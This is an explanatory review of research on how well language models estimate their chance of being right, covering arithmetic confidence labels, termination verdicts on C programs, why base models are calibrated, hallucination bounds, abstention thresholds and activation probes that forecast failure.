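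Each label reflects how often the model gets that type of question right, regardless of whether the particular answer is correct. In one set of examples, the correct answer 58 − 7 = 51 has a label of 44%, and the correct answer 517 − 898 = −381 has 67%. The model is therefore learning something closer to an advance forecast than to confidence in a given answer. Lin and colleagues noticed that with longer training, the model kept getting closer to the labels, but its predictions for individual answers stopped improving or got worse. They stopped training after about 2,700 of the roughly 10,000 examples.

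They evaluated the results using the Brier score and a version of ECE in which every group contains the same number of answers.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated as one of five words | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
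| Token probabilities, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

(The five words were arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam". They worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest".)

The bottom row gives every answer the average accuracy from the training tasks. Its calibration error is simply the difference between that average and the accuracy $a$ on the test, so the Brier score splits as in the previous section. For Multi-answer,

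$$0.341 = 0.311^2 + a(1-a),$$

which gives $a \approx 0.58$. The same calculation gives about 0.18 for Multiply-divide. Someone who knew these two accuracies and nothing else could score $a(1-a)$, or 0.244 and 0.146. A lower score is only possible for a confidence that varies with the chance of being right.

On Multi-answer, the stated numbers scored 0.220 and were the only method to pass this test. On Multiply-divide they scored 0.155 and failed, but their calibration error of 0.19 accounts for at least $0.19^2 \approx 0.036$ of that score. Without it, they would have scored about 0.12 or lower, which is better than the 0.146 needed to pass. The numbers did separate likelier from less likely answers, but they were too far from the actual accuracy. GPT-3's token probabilities had the best Brier score on Multiply-divide, without any training. They did badly on Multi-answer, where a model that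 splits its probability among many acceptable primes looks unsure of each one.

Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalises reasonably well to both sets. That seems fair for Multi-answer but overstated for Multiply-divide. Even on Multi-answer the model was underconfident, because it had trained on tasks it usually got wrong. It also seemed able to write only percentages that had appeared in training. When Lin and colleagues trained it on Multiply-divide instead, where labels above 50% were rare, the calibration error of its numbers on Multi-answer rose from 0.164 to 0.407.

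A model could get some of these results just by learning that long numbers are hard. To test this, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the same training labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its Brier scores were 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide. They compared it with the version of GPT-3 that used words, which was barely better on Multi-answer (0.290) but clearly better on Multiply-divide (0.127). The version that used numbers was much better than the regression on Multi-answer (0.220) but only a little better on Multiply-divide (0.155), where their calibration errors were nearly equal.

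So these three cues don't explain everything. But the regression was fitted without examples of operations such as naming a prime, while GPT-3 was trained on plenty of text about primes. GPT-3 could have learned more than the regression about which questions are easy, without checking any of its answers.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-3 already had useful information before this training. With 50 labelled examples in the prompt and no change to its weights, it was almost as well calibrated as after training. Fifty examples seem too few for it to learn a new measure of difficulty covering so many tasks. A linear probe on GPT-3's representations of questions and answers also beat the regression on Multiply-divide, with a Brier score of 0.140, but did slightly worse on Multi-answer.

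### Predicting what code will print

Predicting the output of a program that takes no outside input would be a natural next test, with the same advantages as arithmetic. Researchers have built benchmarks for output prediction, but there is little evidence on whether models are more confident when their predictions are right.

Calibration research on code mostly studies programs that the model has written. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) tries to estimate which parts of a generated program will need repair, and checks the repairs against hidden tests. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) looks at models that are confident in insecure code, and notes that most earlier work measured confidence on general tasks or on whether code functions correctly. In both studies, whether the code is right depends partly on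 what the program is supposed to do. A model may misjudge its code because it misunderstood the request, so its calibration on these tasks doesn't show how well it would judge its own prediction of a program's output.

### Will this program ever stop?

There is better evidence on how well models judge a related question, whether a program eventually stops or runs forever. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for every program. Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but no finite run can show that it never will, which takes an argument that covers infinitely many steps.

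*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for software verification tools. Some inputs can take any value, and a program counts as terminating only if it stops for every possible value. About 66% of the programs terminate. The models could answer that a program terminates, that it can run forever, or that they didn't know.

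A model that answered "runs forever" also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states containing a loop that the program can repeat forever. One example program in the study reads a number $x$ and keeps adding 2 to it while it is even. In the witness, the program enters the loop with an even $x$, adds 2, and returns to the start of the loop with $x$ still even. The verification tool UAutomizer then checked whether the program could follow that path.

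Four of the models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and CWM, an open model from Meta) reasoned before answering, but they often had no valid proof for their verdicts. Only GPT-4o, included for comparison, answered without a reasoning mode.

The competition's scoring punishes overconfidence. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, and a correct "runs forever" earns 1 if the witness is valid and 0 if it isn't. "Unknown" earns 0. Wrongly answering "runs forever" costs 16 points, and wrongly answering "terminates" costs 32. A model that gives probability $p$ to termination should answer "terminates" only if

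$$2p - 32(1-p) > 0,$$

which means $p$ above 32/34, or about 94%. The threshold for "runs forever" is also 94% if the witness is sure to be valid. If only 41% of witnesses are valid, it rises to 97.5%. The prompt told the models which errors were worst and that "unknown" carried no penalty, but not the number of points, so they couldn't have worked out these thresholds exactly.

Sultan and colleagues scored single answers. They also scored a stricter procedure that sampled ten answers, accepted a verdict only if there was no disagreement among them, and otherwise returned "unknown".

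| | Score, single answer | Score, ten answers must agree | Correct "runs forever" verdicts with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

The top three tools in the competition were PROTON (3,685), UAutomizer (3,334) and AProVE (2,219), out of a possible 4,079. With ten answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come between PROTON and UAutomizer, although the models and the tools ran under different conditions and at different cost.

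GPT-4o's single answers scored worse than answering "unknown" every time, which would have scored 0. Qwen3-32B also declined too rarely. It answered "unknown" only 2% of the time, but its ten answers disagreed on 23% of programs, and treating those disagreements as doubt raised its score from 225 to 2,895. Disagreement between samples therefore helped identify errors that the model hadn't marked "unknown". GPT-5 gained much less because its answers disagreed on only 3% of programs.

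### What a verdict without a proof is worth

Fewer than half of GPT-5's correct "runs forever" verdicts came with a valid witness. All of its witnesses were well formed, so formatting errors don't explain the low share. Sultan and colleagues used only one validator, but the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, so the share could be somewhat higher under the competition's rules.

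A model can also give a simpler form of evidence by writing a condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever, such as "$x$ is even". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition 87% of the time and a correct witness 80% of the time. On another 40 programs whose conditions involved products and squares, it gave the exact condition about 77% of the time. This suggests that the model can usually support its verdict with evidence when the program is short. Correct verdicts without a valid witness tended to involve longer code.

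The study's figures imply that GPT-5's "runs forever" verdicts were correct about 95% of the time even when the witness failed the check. Valid witnesses accompanied 40.1% of all these verdicts and 41.4% of the correct ones, so about 97% of the verdicts were correct. Out of 100 verdicts, about 40 had a valid witness, 57 were correct without one, and 3 were wrong, which means about 57 of the 60 without a valid witness were correct. The same calculation gives 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The competition gives no points for verdicts without a valid witness, but they would still be useful to a programmer looking for a bug.

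That 95% is GPT-5's record on one collection of programs, and it could be quite different on another. About a third of the competition's programs can run forever, partly because the organisers include bugs on purpose. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 programs in another collection can run forever. If GPT-5's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag 98 of them and wrongly flag about 165 of the others, so only 37% of its "runs forever" verdicts would be right. Its error rates would probably change too. It failed on 15% of the competition's multi-threaded programs, which do several things at once, but almost never on simple loops and recursion.

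A valid witness avoids this problem because anyone can check it, usually in under a second, and a sound check is enough to confirm the answer regardless of the model's record. The study has no equivalent for programs that stop, so a model earns 2 points for a correct "terminates" without proving it. A wrong "terminates" is the mistake that lets an endless loop into working software.

The competition's programs are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because scores fell as the code got longer and because the models could state input conditions in a format that isn't available online. Renaming functions and variables also made no difference, though that test used a different set of programs. These arguments are reasonable, but scores could also fall with length because longer programs are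 harder to memorise. Testing the models on new programs would give a better estimate of how often an unproved verdict is right.

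## Why would training on text produce calibrated guesses, and what breaks them?

GPT-3's token probabilities got the best Brier score on Multiply-divide, although nobody had trained the model to be calibrated. A base model learns only to predict text, so any calibration it has must be a by-product. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) proposes an explanation for this that also predicts when calibration should fail, and tests those predictions on open models.

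### Grouping answers by meaning

Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore put answers with the same meaning into one group. If $B_x(z)$ is the group containing the answer $z$ to question $x$, the model's probability for group $k$ is the total probability of the strings in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

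Semantic confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the model counts as correct if the most probable group is the right answer. The model is calibrated if it is correct on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. Researchers can't add up the probabilities of all possible strings, so they estimate semantic confidence by sampling, which makes it the same as sampling agreement.

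### An easy way to lower the loss

Base models train to minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The token losses for a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ add up to $-\ln p(y \mid x)$.

Suppose that on some large set of questions a model has a semantic confidence of 70%, but its top group is right only 60% of the time. Counting only whether the top group is right or wrong, its average loss is

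$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If it lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

The model saves about 0.023 per question without learning anything about which answers are right.

To make this change, the model multiplies the probability of every string in the top group by 0.643, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The top group goes from 0.7 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.3) = 0.6. The probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" keep the same ratio, as do those of the answers outside the top group. The parts of the loss that depend on these ratios therefore cancel, and the two-outcome calculation gives the exact saving no matter how many strings there are.

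More generally, write the factor as $e^{\tau}$, the confidence as $c$ and the accuracy as $a$. The loss changes by

$$\Delta L(\tau) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau.$$

The slope of this curve at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$, the gap between confidence and accuracy. Because the curve is convex, making no change is best exactly when $c = a$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, where the factor can differ between confidence levels. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such adjustments could barely lower its loss.

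### The model has to predict its own answers

This doesn't yet show that trained models are calibrated, because a model writes one token at a time and can't rescale whole answers directly. It has to adjust the probability of each token on the way to the answer. Let $g$ be the probability that the answer will end up in the top group if the model writes a particular token next. The adjustment multiplies that token's probability by

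$$1 - g + e^{\tau} g$$

before rescaling. With $e^{\tau} = 0.643$, a token that leads to the top answer 90% of the time gets a multiplier of 0.68, and one that leads to it 10% of the time gets 0.96.

Before it writes the first token, the model therefore needs to estimate the probability that it will give its most likely answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from these estimates. The model only has to know which answers it is likely to give, not which answer is correct.

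A model can predict its own answer more easily when it answers at once. If it writes "51,158,763" with no working, the first token fixes part of the answer. If it starts with "First, multiply 8,347 by 6,000", it could still end up with many different products, and predicting which one would require much of the calculation ahead. Chain of thought is useful because it adds computation, but that extra computation also removes the reason to expect calibration.

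This explanation uses a theorem that calibration is equivalent to the absence of a helpful adjustment, but it also assumes, without proof, that training finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. Błasiok and colleagues earlier proved a related result, roughly that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves little to gain from those adjustments. But real training doesn't find an exact minimum. The circuit theorem shows only that a model could represent the adjustments easily, and training might still fail to learn them.

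The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. A base model's training text includes much more than school word problems, so Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that a model trained on enough varied text behaves as if it had been trained on the test distribution. They expect this assumption to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Base models that answer at once

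To test the predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-style mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard). Five worked examples in the prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for mathematics, with a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1.

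Nearly all the base models that answered immediately were well calibrated, whether they wrote a phrase or a full sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, and higher accuracy did not come with better calibration. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with size.

The mathematics results are the most relevant to logical uncertainty. A base model that answers a word problem immediately often gets it wrong, but the agreement between its samples roughly matches how often its top answer is right. A weak model can achieve this by spreading its answers more widely. As with Model A, though, good calibration doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence helps find mistakes.

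Nakkiran and colleagues also tested directly whether calibration depends on a model being able to predict its own answers. They collected 50 answers to GSM8K questions from each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They then used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, to train each model to produce final answers straight from the question with the same frequencies. For chain of thought, this meant predicting the final answer without any of the reasoning. They measured the remaining error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies match the real ones exactly.

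The models whose answers were easy to predict in this way were also well calibrated. The chain-of-thought cases had large prediction errors and large calibration errors. So did the smallest model when it answered in sentences, which suggests that predictability matters even without reasoning. But the experiment covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, from one model family on one dataset, and the five chain-of-thought cases could differ from the rest in other ways.

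### What rewards do to the probabilities

The explanation depends on log loss. Supervised fine-tuning, a kind of post-training in which the model learns to copy example responses, also uses log loss, but training on rewards doesn't.

Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to two answers, one of which is right with probability 0.6. If it gives that answer with probability $p$, its expected accuracy is

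$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.$$

At $p = 0.6$ the model is right 52% of the time, and at $p = 1$ it is right 60% of the time, so a reward for correct answers pushes $p$ towards 1. At $p = 1$ all the model's samples agree, so its semantic confidence is 100% while its accuracy is 60%. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, so training may stop well before $p$ reaches 1.

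The assistant models in the study did tend to be overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of the same Mistral model. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the rejected one.

Nakkiran and colleagues changed "RL instruction-tuning" to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version. The new wording is safer because DPO trains directly on pairs of responses without the usual reinforcement-learning loop, and not every kind of instruction-tuning harms calibration equally.

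*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found a similar change on multiple-choice questions. For four open training recipes, overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) was 9.3 percentage points higher after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning. The recipes overlap in method and data, so they aren't four independent tests.

Some of the damage may be easy to repair. Moon cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature. This adjustment works if training has exaggerated the differences between probabilities but kept their order. It couldn't help the model in the example above once $p$ reached 1, because the 60% answers would then have the same probability as answers that are always right. Developers can also change the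 reward so that it scores stated confidence along with correctness.

### When the most common answer is nearly always right

Base models with a chain of thought were also poorly calibrated on both mathematics sets, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but its semantic confidence is only 60%. If this happens on every question, accuracy is 100% and the model is underconfident by 40 points. On GSM8K, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the most common answer was almost always right, even though it often had only a weak plurality of the samples.

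The 60% is still a good estimate of the chance that one more run will succeed, but it is much too low for the chance that the most common answer in a vote is correct.

Assistants with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and mostly overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. This is hard to reconcile with Müller and colleagues' finding that agreement between ten samples was well calibrated for long responses, including those of assistants. The two studies used different models, questions and scoring rules, which might explain the difference. Also, if agreement is too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones, a test that mixes them could make agreement look better calibrated than it is on either kind.

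All these results concern sampling agreement. Nakkiran and colleagues left stated confidence out of their study, and the argument against chain of thought doesn't apply to it, because a model that has finished reasoning can read its answer instead of having to predict it. We can't infer from the theory whether the confidence the model then states will be accurate.

### Why calibrated models make errors

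Calibrated guesses can still be wrong most of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models produce false statements because they fit their training text well, and would produce them even if that text contained no mistakes.

Their argument compares writing a response with a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half the items in this task are valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are random errors. A language model can do the task if we label a response valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid responses, then

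$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of items it misclassifies. $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses it labels valid and the total probability of those responses in the training text.

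The proof considers the two ways to misclassify a response. An error that the model labels valid has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so if there are many such errors, the model often writes them. If the model instead rejects many valid responses, those responses together have a probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. But when $\delta$ is small, all the rejected responses, valid responses and errors together, must have about as much probability as they do in the training text, so errors must make up the difference. The factor of 2 appears because valid responses and errors are each half of the test.

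Take a distant digit of pi. Suppose the training text always gives such digits correctly, and the model can't compute them, so it gives each digit a probability of one tenth. There is one valid response and there are nine errors, so the threshold is 1/9. The model's probabilities are all below it, which means the model rejects every digit and misclassifies all the valid items, half the test. With $\delta = 0$, the error rate must be at least

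$$2 \times \tfrac12 - \tfrac19 \approx 0.89,$$

and it is actually 0.9. The model is also perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 10% and an accuracy of 10%.

Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining for the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration. $\delta$ is the slope of the loss, at the starting point, as a common factor rescales the probabilities of all the responses the model labels valid. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, in which the base model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but less so after reinforcement learning.

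A model that always writes "I don't know" avoids these errors. If the training text always gives the digit, this model has $\delta = 1$, so the bound no longer requires it to make errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", by which they mean calibration to the training text. A model that declines to name the digit can still correctly report that its best guess has a 10% chance of being right.

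### Counting letters and decrypting messages

Models can misclassify responses for many reasons, and the bound covers all of them. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their other examples are closer to logical uncertainty, because the answer follows from information the model already has.

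When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 incorrectly answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Other models gave answers as high as 7. Models struggle with this question partly because they read the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts letters by writing them out one at a time. Assuming that the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 is a poor model for this task, much as a straight line is a poor model of a circle.

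They prove a bound for this kind of failure that doesn't involve $\delta$. When each question has exactly one correct response out of $C$ options, and "I don't know" isn't one of them,

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \tfrac1C\right)\mathrm{opt},$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that type can achieve. Their example is a trigram model, which sees only the two previous words. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence is too far back. With $C = 2$ and $\mathrm{opt} = 1/2$, it must get at least half of such sentences wrong, however much text it trains on.

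For decryption, Kalai and colleagues imagine training text with many questions of the form "What is the decryption of $h$?", each followed by the correct message. They say a classifier $\beta$-breaks the encryption if it misclassifies at most a share $(1-\beta)/2$ of the items, so $\beta = 0$ is coin-tossing and $\beta = 1$ is perfect. If the model doesn't $\beta$-break the encryption, and there are $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible messages, it gives a wrong decryption with probability at least

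$$1 - \beta - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{M}| - 1} - \delta.$$

With a million messages and $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 99% for a model with $\delta = 0$.

This can be a case of logical uncertainty. If the key is short, the examples in the training text may determine it, since someone with unlimited time could try every key until one fitted them all. The model would then lack only the computation. If the key is as long as all the messages combined, the examples might not determine it, and the model would also lack information. The bound is the same in both cases, so we can use it to measure how often the model fails but not to identify which kind of uncertainty is responsible.

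### No marks for "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this, because most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Any guess that might be right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this grading, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

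On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

They propose telling the model the scoring rule as part of the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer if

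$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which is the same as $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 version gives 2 points for 75%, which is a slip.) The termination competition in the previous section has the same kind of rule.

Some benchmarks already penalise errors. AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions and scores models from −100 to 100, with zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Kalai and colleagues object that a fixed penalty like this suits some uses and not others. They also want existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because separate tests for hallucination rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

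To show how accuracy scores discourage improvement, they tested a simple method for reducing errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and declined to answer if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

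### Do models follow a stated threshold?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* disputes the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues say their bound would still apply if, as some suggest, mistakes were removed from the training text and examples of "I don't know" were added, because it already assumes text without mistakes and allows such examples.

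Some wrong answers come from learned errors rather than guesses, though. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the example of TruthfulQA, where models repeat common human misconceptions. Learned errors can also occur in arithmetic. A model that drops the same carry every time has no uncertainty to report, so credit for "I don't know" won't help. Kalai and colleagues accept that false training text can be a separate cause of errors. Their review shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing benchmarks cause.

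Moon used 1,000 factual questions to test whether 12 checkpoints of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, follow a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, every checkpoint scored worse than it would have by declining every question. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording of the instruction and not to the threshold.

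This might be because the models didn't know how likely they were to be right. So Moon gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, and asked them whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models scored 0.037. The scale is strict, since a model that responded gradually would get only about 0.22, but their score is low even by that standard.

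Larger models do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models in the *Nature* case study declined more questions as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, they still scored worse than they would have by always declining.

The proposal is meant to change what developers train for, so these results don't refute it, but they do suggest that such training may not be simple. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow two thresholds, and it didn't follow other thresholds consistently. After training on four, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test fixed in advance, mainly because its decisions often differed from the rule it was trained on.

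The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon corrected each model's P(True) score using questions with known answers, then kept an answer only if the corrected score was above the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore never lets more answers through. At a 50% threshold, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction when the correction used the same questions as the test. But at 75%, it did worse than the instruction when the correction used TriviaQA and the test used PopQA.

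## Can a model tell in advance whether it will solve a problem?

A model can check its answer only after generating it. A forecast made beforehand would let a user skip a hopeless problem or send it to a stronger model. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), getting a confidence score from a model with 8 billion parameters took at most 44 milliseconds before the model wrote anything, and tens to hundreds of seconds when it had to finish its answer first. However, the early score ranked answers less well. It is the same for every attempt at a question, so it can't separate the attempts that succeed from those that fail.

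### Training a model to predict "I know"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a 52-billion-parameter model answer each question 30 times, then trained an extra output on the model to predict, from the question alone, the share of its answers that were correct.

When trained only on TriviaQA, the forecaster was well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.864. On arithmetic, its AUROC was even higher, at 0.928, so its forecasts were good at ranking problems by how likely the model was to solve them. But the probabilities themselves were poorly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 when the training included arithmetic.

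The forecasts also rose when Kadavath and colleagues added the beginning of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem as a hint, and longer hints generally raised them more. Everything in a correct hint already follows from the problem, so the model was responding to a computation that someone else had done for it. Incorrect hints partly misled the model.

A forecaster could do well on these tests just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check for this, the researchers compared two models of equal size trained on different text. Each model's forecasts were only 5 to 7 percentage points higher on questions that it alone got right than on questions that only the other model got right. So the forecasts contained only a little information specific to each model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives another reason for caution. An outside model predicted a model's behaviour better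 than the model itself did when both had the same record of its past behaviour.

### Reading a forecast from the activations

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, left the models unchanged and trained probes on their activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, before the models produced any output. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and a non-linear one passes them through a small neural network.

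One set of problems came from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students, and had difficulty scores based on the students' results. Lugoloobi and colleagues could therefore train probes to predict both how hard students found a problem and how often the model solved it. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

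This doesn't necessarily mean that models represent human difficulty better than their own. A predictor that used only word frequencies reached 0.72 to 0.74, so much of human difficulty can be predicted from the wording. The measured success rates for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, were also noisy because the researchers ran it only five times per problem. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, it still has a 59% chance of getting all five runs correct, and if it solves a problem 98% of the time, that chance is 90%. Even a perfect forecast of the true rates would therefore often rank such problems differently from the measured rates.

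The probes trained on the model's own results did predict its failures better than the students' scores did. Lugoloobi and colleagues used such probes to choose among five options, consisting of two smaller models and GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings. For each problem, they picked the option with the highest value of

$$\hat p - \lambda \hat c,$$

where $\hat p$ is the forecast, $\hat c$ is the average cost and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, this matched the accuracy of the best single option, 92%, at about 70% lower cost.

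### Why longer reasoning is harder to foresee

The forecasts became less accurate as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned longer. In the table, the accuracy and AUROC columns refer to a majority vote over five answers to mathematics problems, and the rank correlations come from the AMC problems.

| Reasoning setting | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe | Rank correlation with success rate, linear probe |
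|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that the model writes more on problems that students find hard, even when it can solve them reliably. They suggest that longer reasoning strengthens a signal of human difficulty, which becomes less related to the model's own chance of failing. They interpret the non-linear probe's 0.76 as a sign that the information is still present at the high setting, but that a weighted sum can't extract it. However, that probe did worse than the linear one at the medium setting, and its rank correlation with the success rate fell to 0.11 at the high setting, so it recovers the information only partially at best.

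A simpler explanation is that longer reasoning removes the failures that are easiest to foresee. Suppose a probe sorts 100 problems into 20 that look hard and 80 that look easy. With little reasoning, the model fails on 10 of the hard-looking problems and 4 of the easy-looking ones. Its accuracy is 86% and the probe's AUROC is 0.80. With more reasoning, it fails on only 4 of the hard-looking problems and still on 4 of the others. Accuracy rises to 92%, and the AUROC becomes

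$$\frac{76}{92}\cdot\frac{4}{8} + \frac12\left(\frac{16}{92}\cdot\frac{4}{8} + \frac{76}{92}\cdot\frac{4}{8}\right) \approx 0.66.$$

The probe sorts the problems as it did before, but its score falls because half of the remaining failures are slips on problems that look easy. These invented numbers give changes close to the measured ones, with no change in what the activations contain.

The results on code fit this explanation. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, more reasoning barely changed either GPT-OSS-20B's success rate within five attempts (77%, 77% and 79%) or the linear probe's AUROC (0.71, 0.67 and 0.69). The size of the fall in AUROC on mathematics is uncertain, because one of the three sets in the average was AIME 2025. The model got 28 of its 30 problems right at the high setting, so the AUROC on that set depends on where the probe ranked two failures.

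These probes can use only what the model computes in a single pass, but success may depend on intermediate results it produces thousands of tokens later. Probes that read activations during reasoning can draw on some of those results. Chance also limits prediction. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem in a set, even a forecaster that knew this would have no basis for ranking the successes above the failures.

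### Asking for a forecast without a solution

A stated forecast doesn't require access to activations, but is hard to get before the model has solved the problem. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, note that a reasoning model can work out a whole answer in its hidden reasoning before it states a probability. They therefore set the reasoning budget to zero and asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks.

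Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. The forecasts improved with general capability among Claude models, but not among GPT or Llama models.

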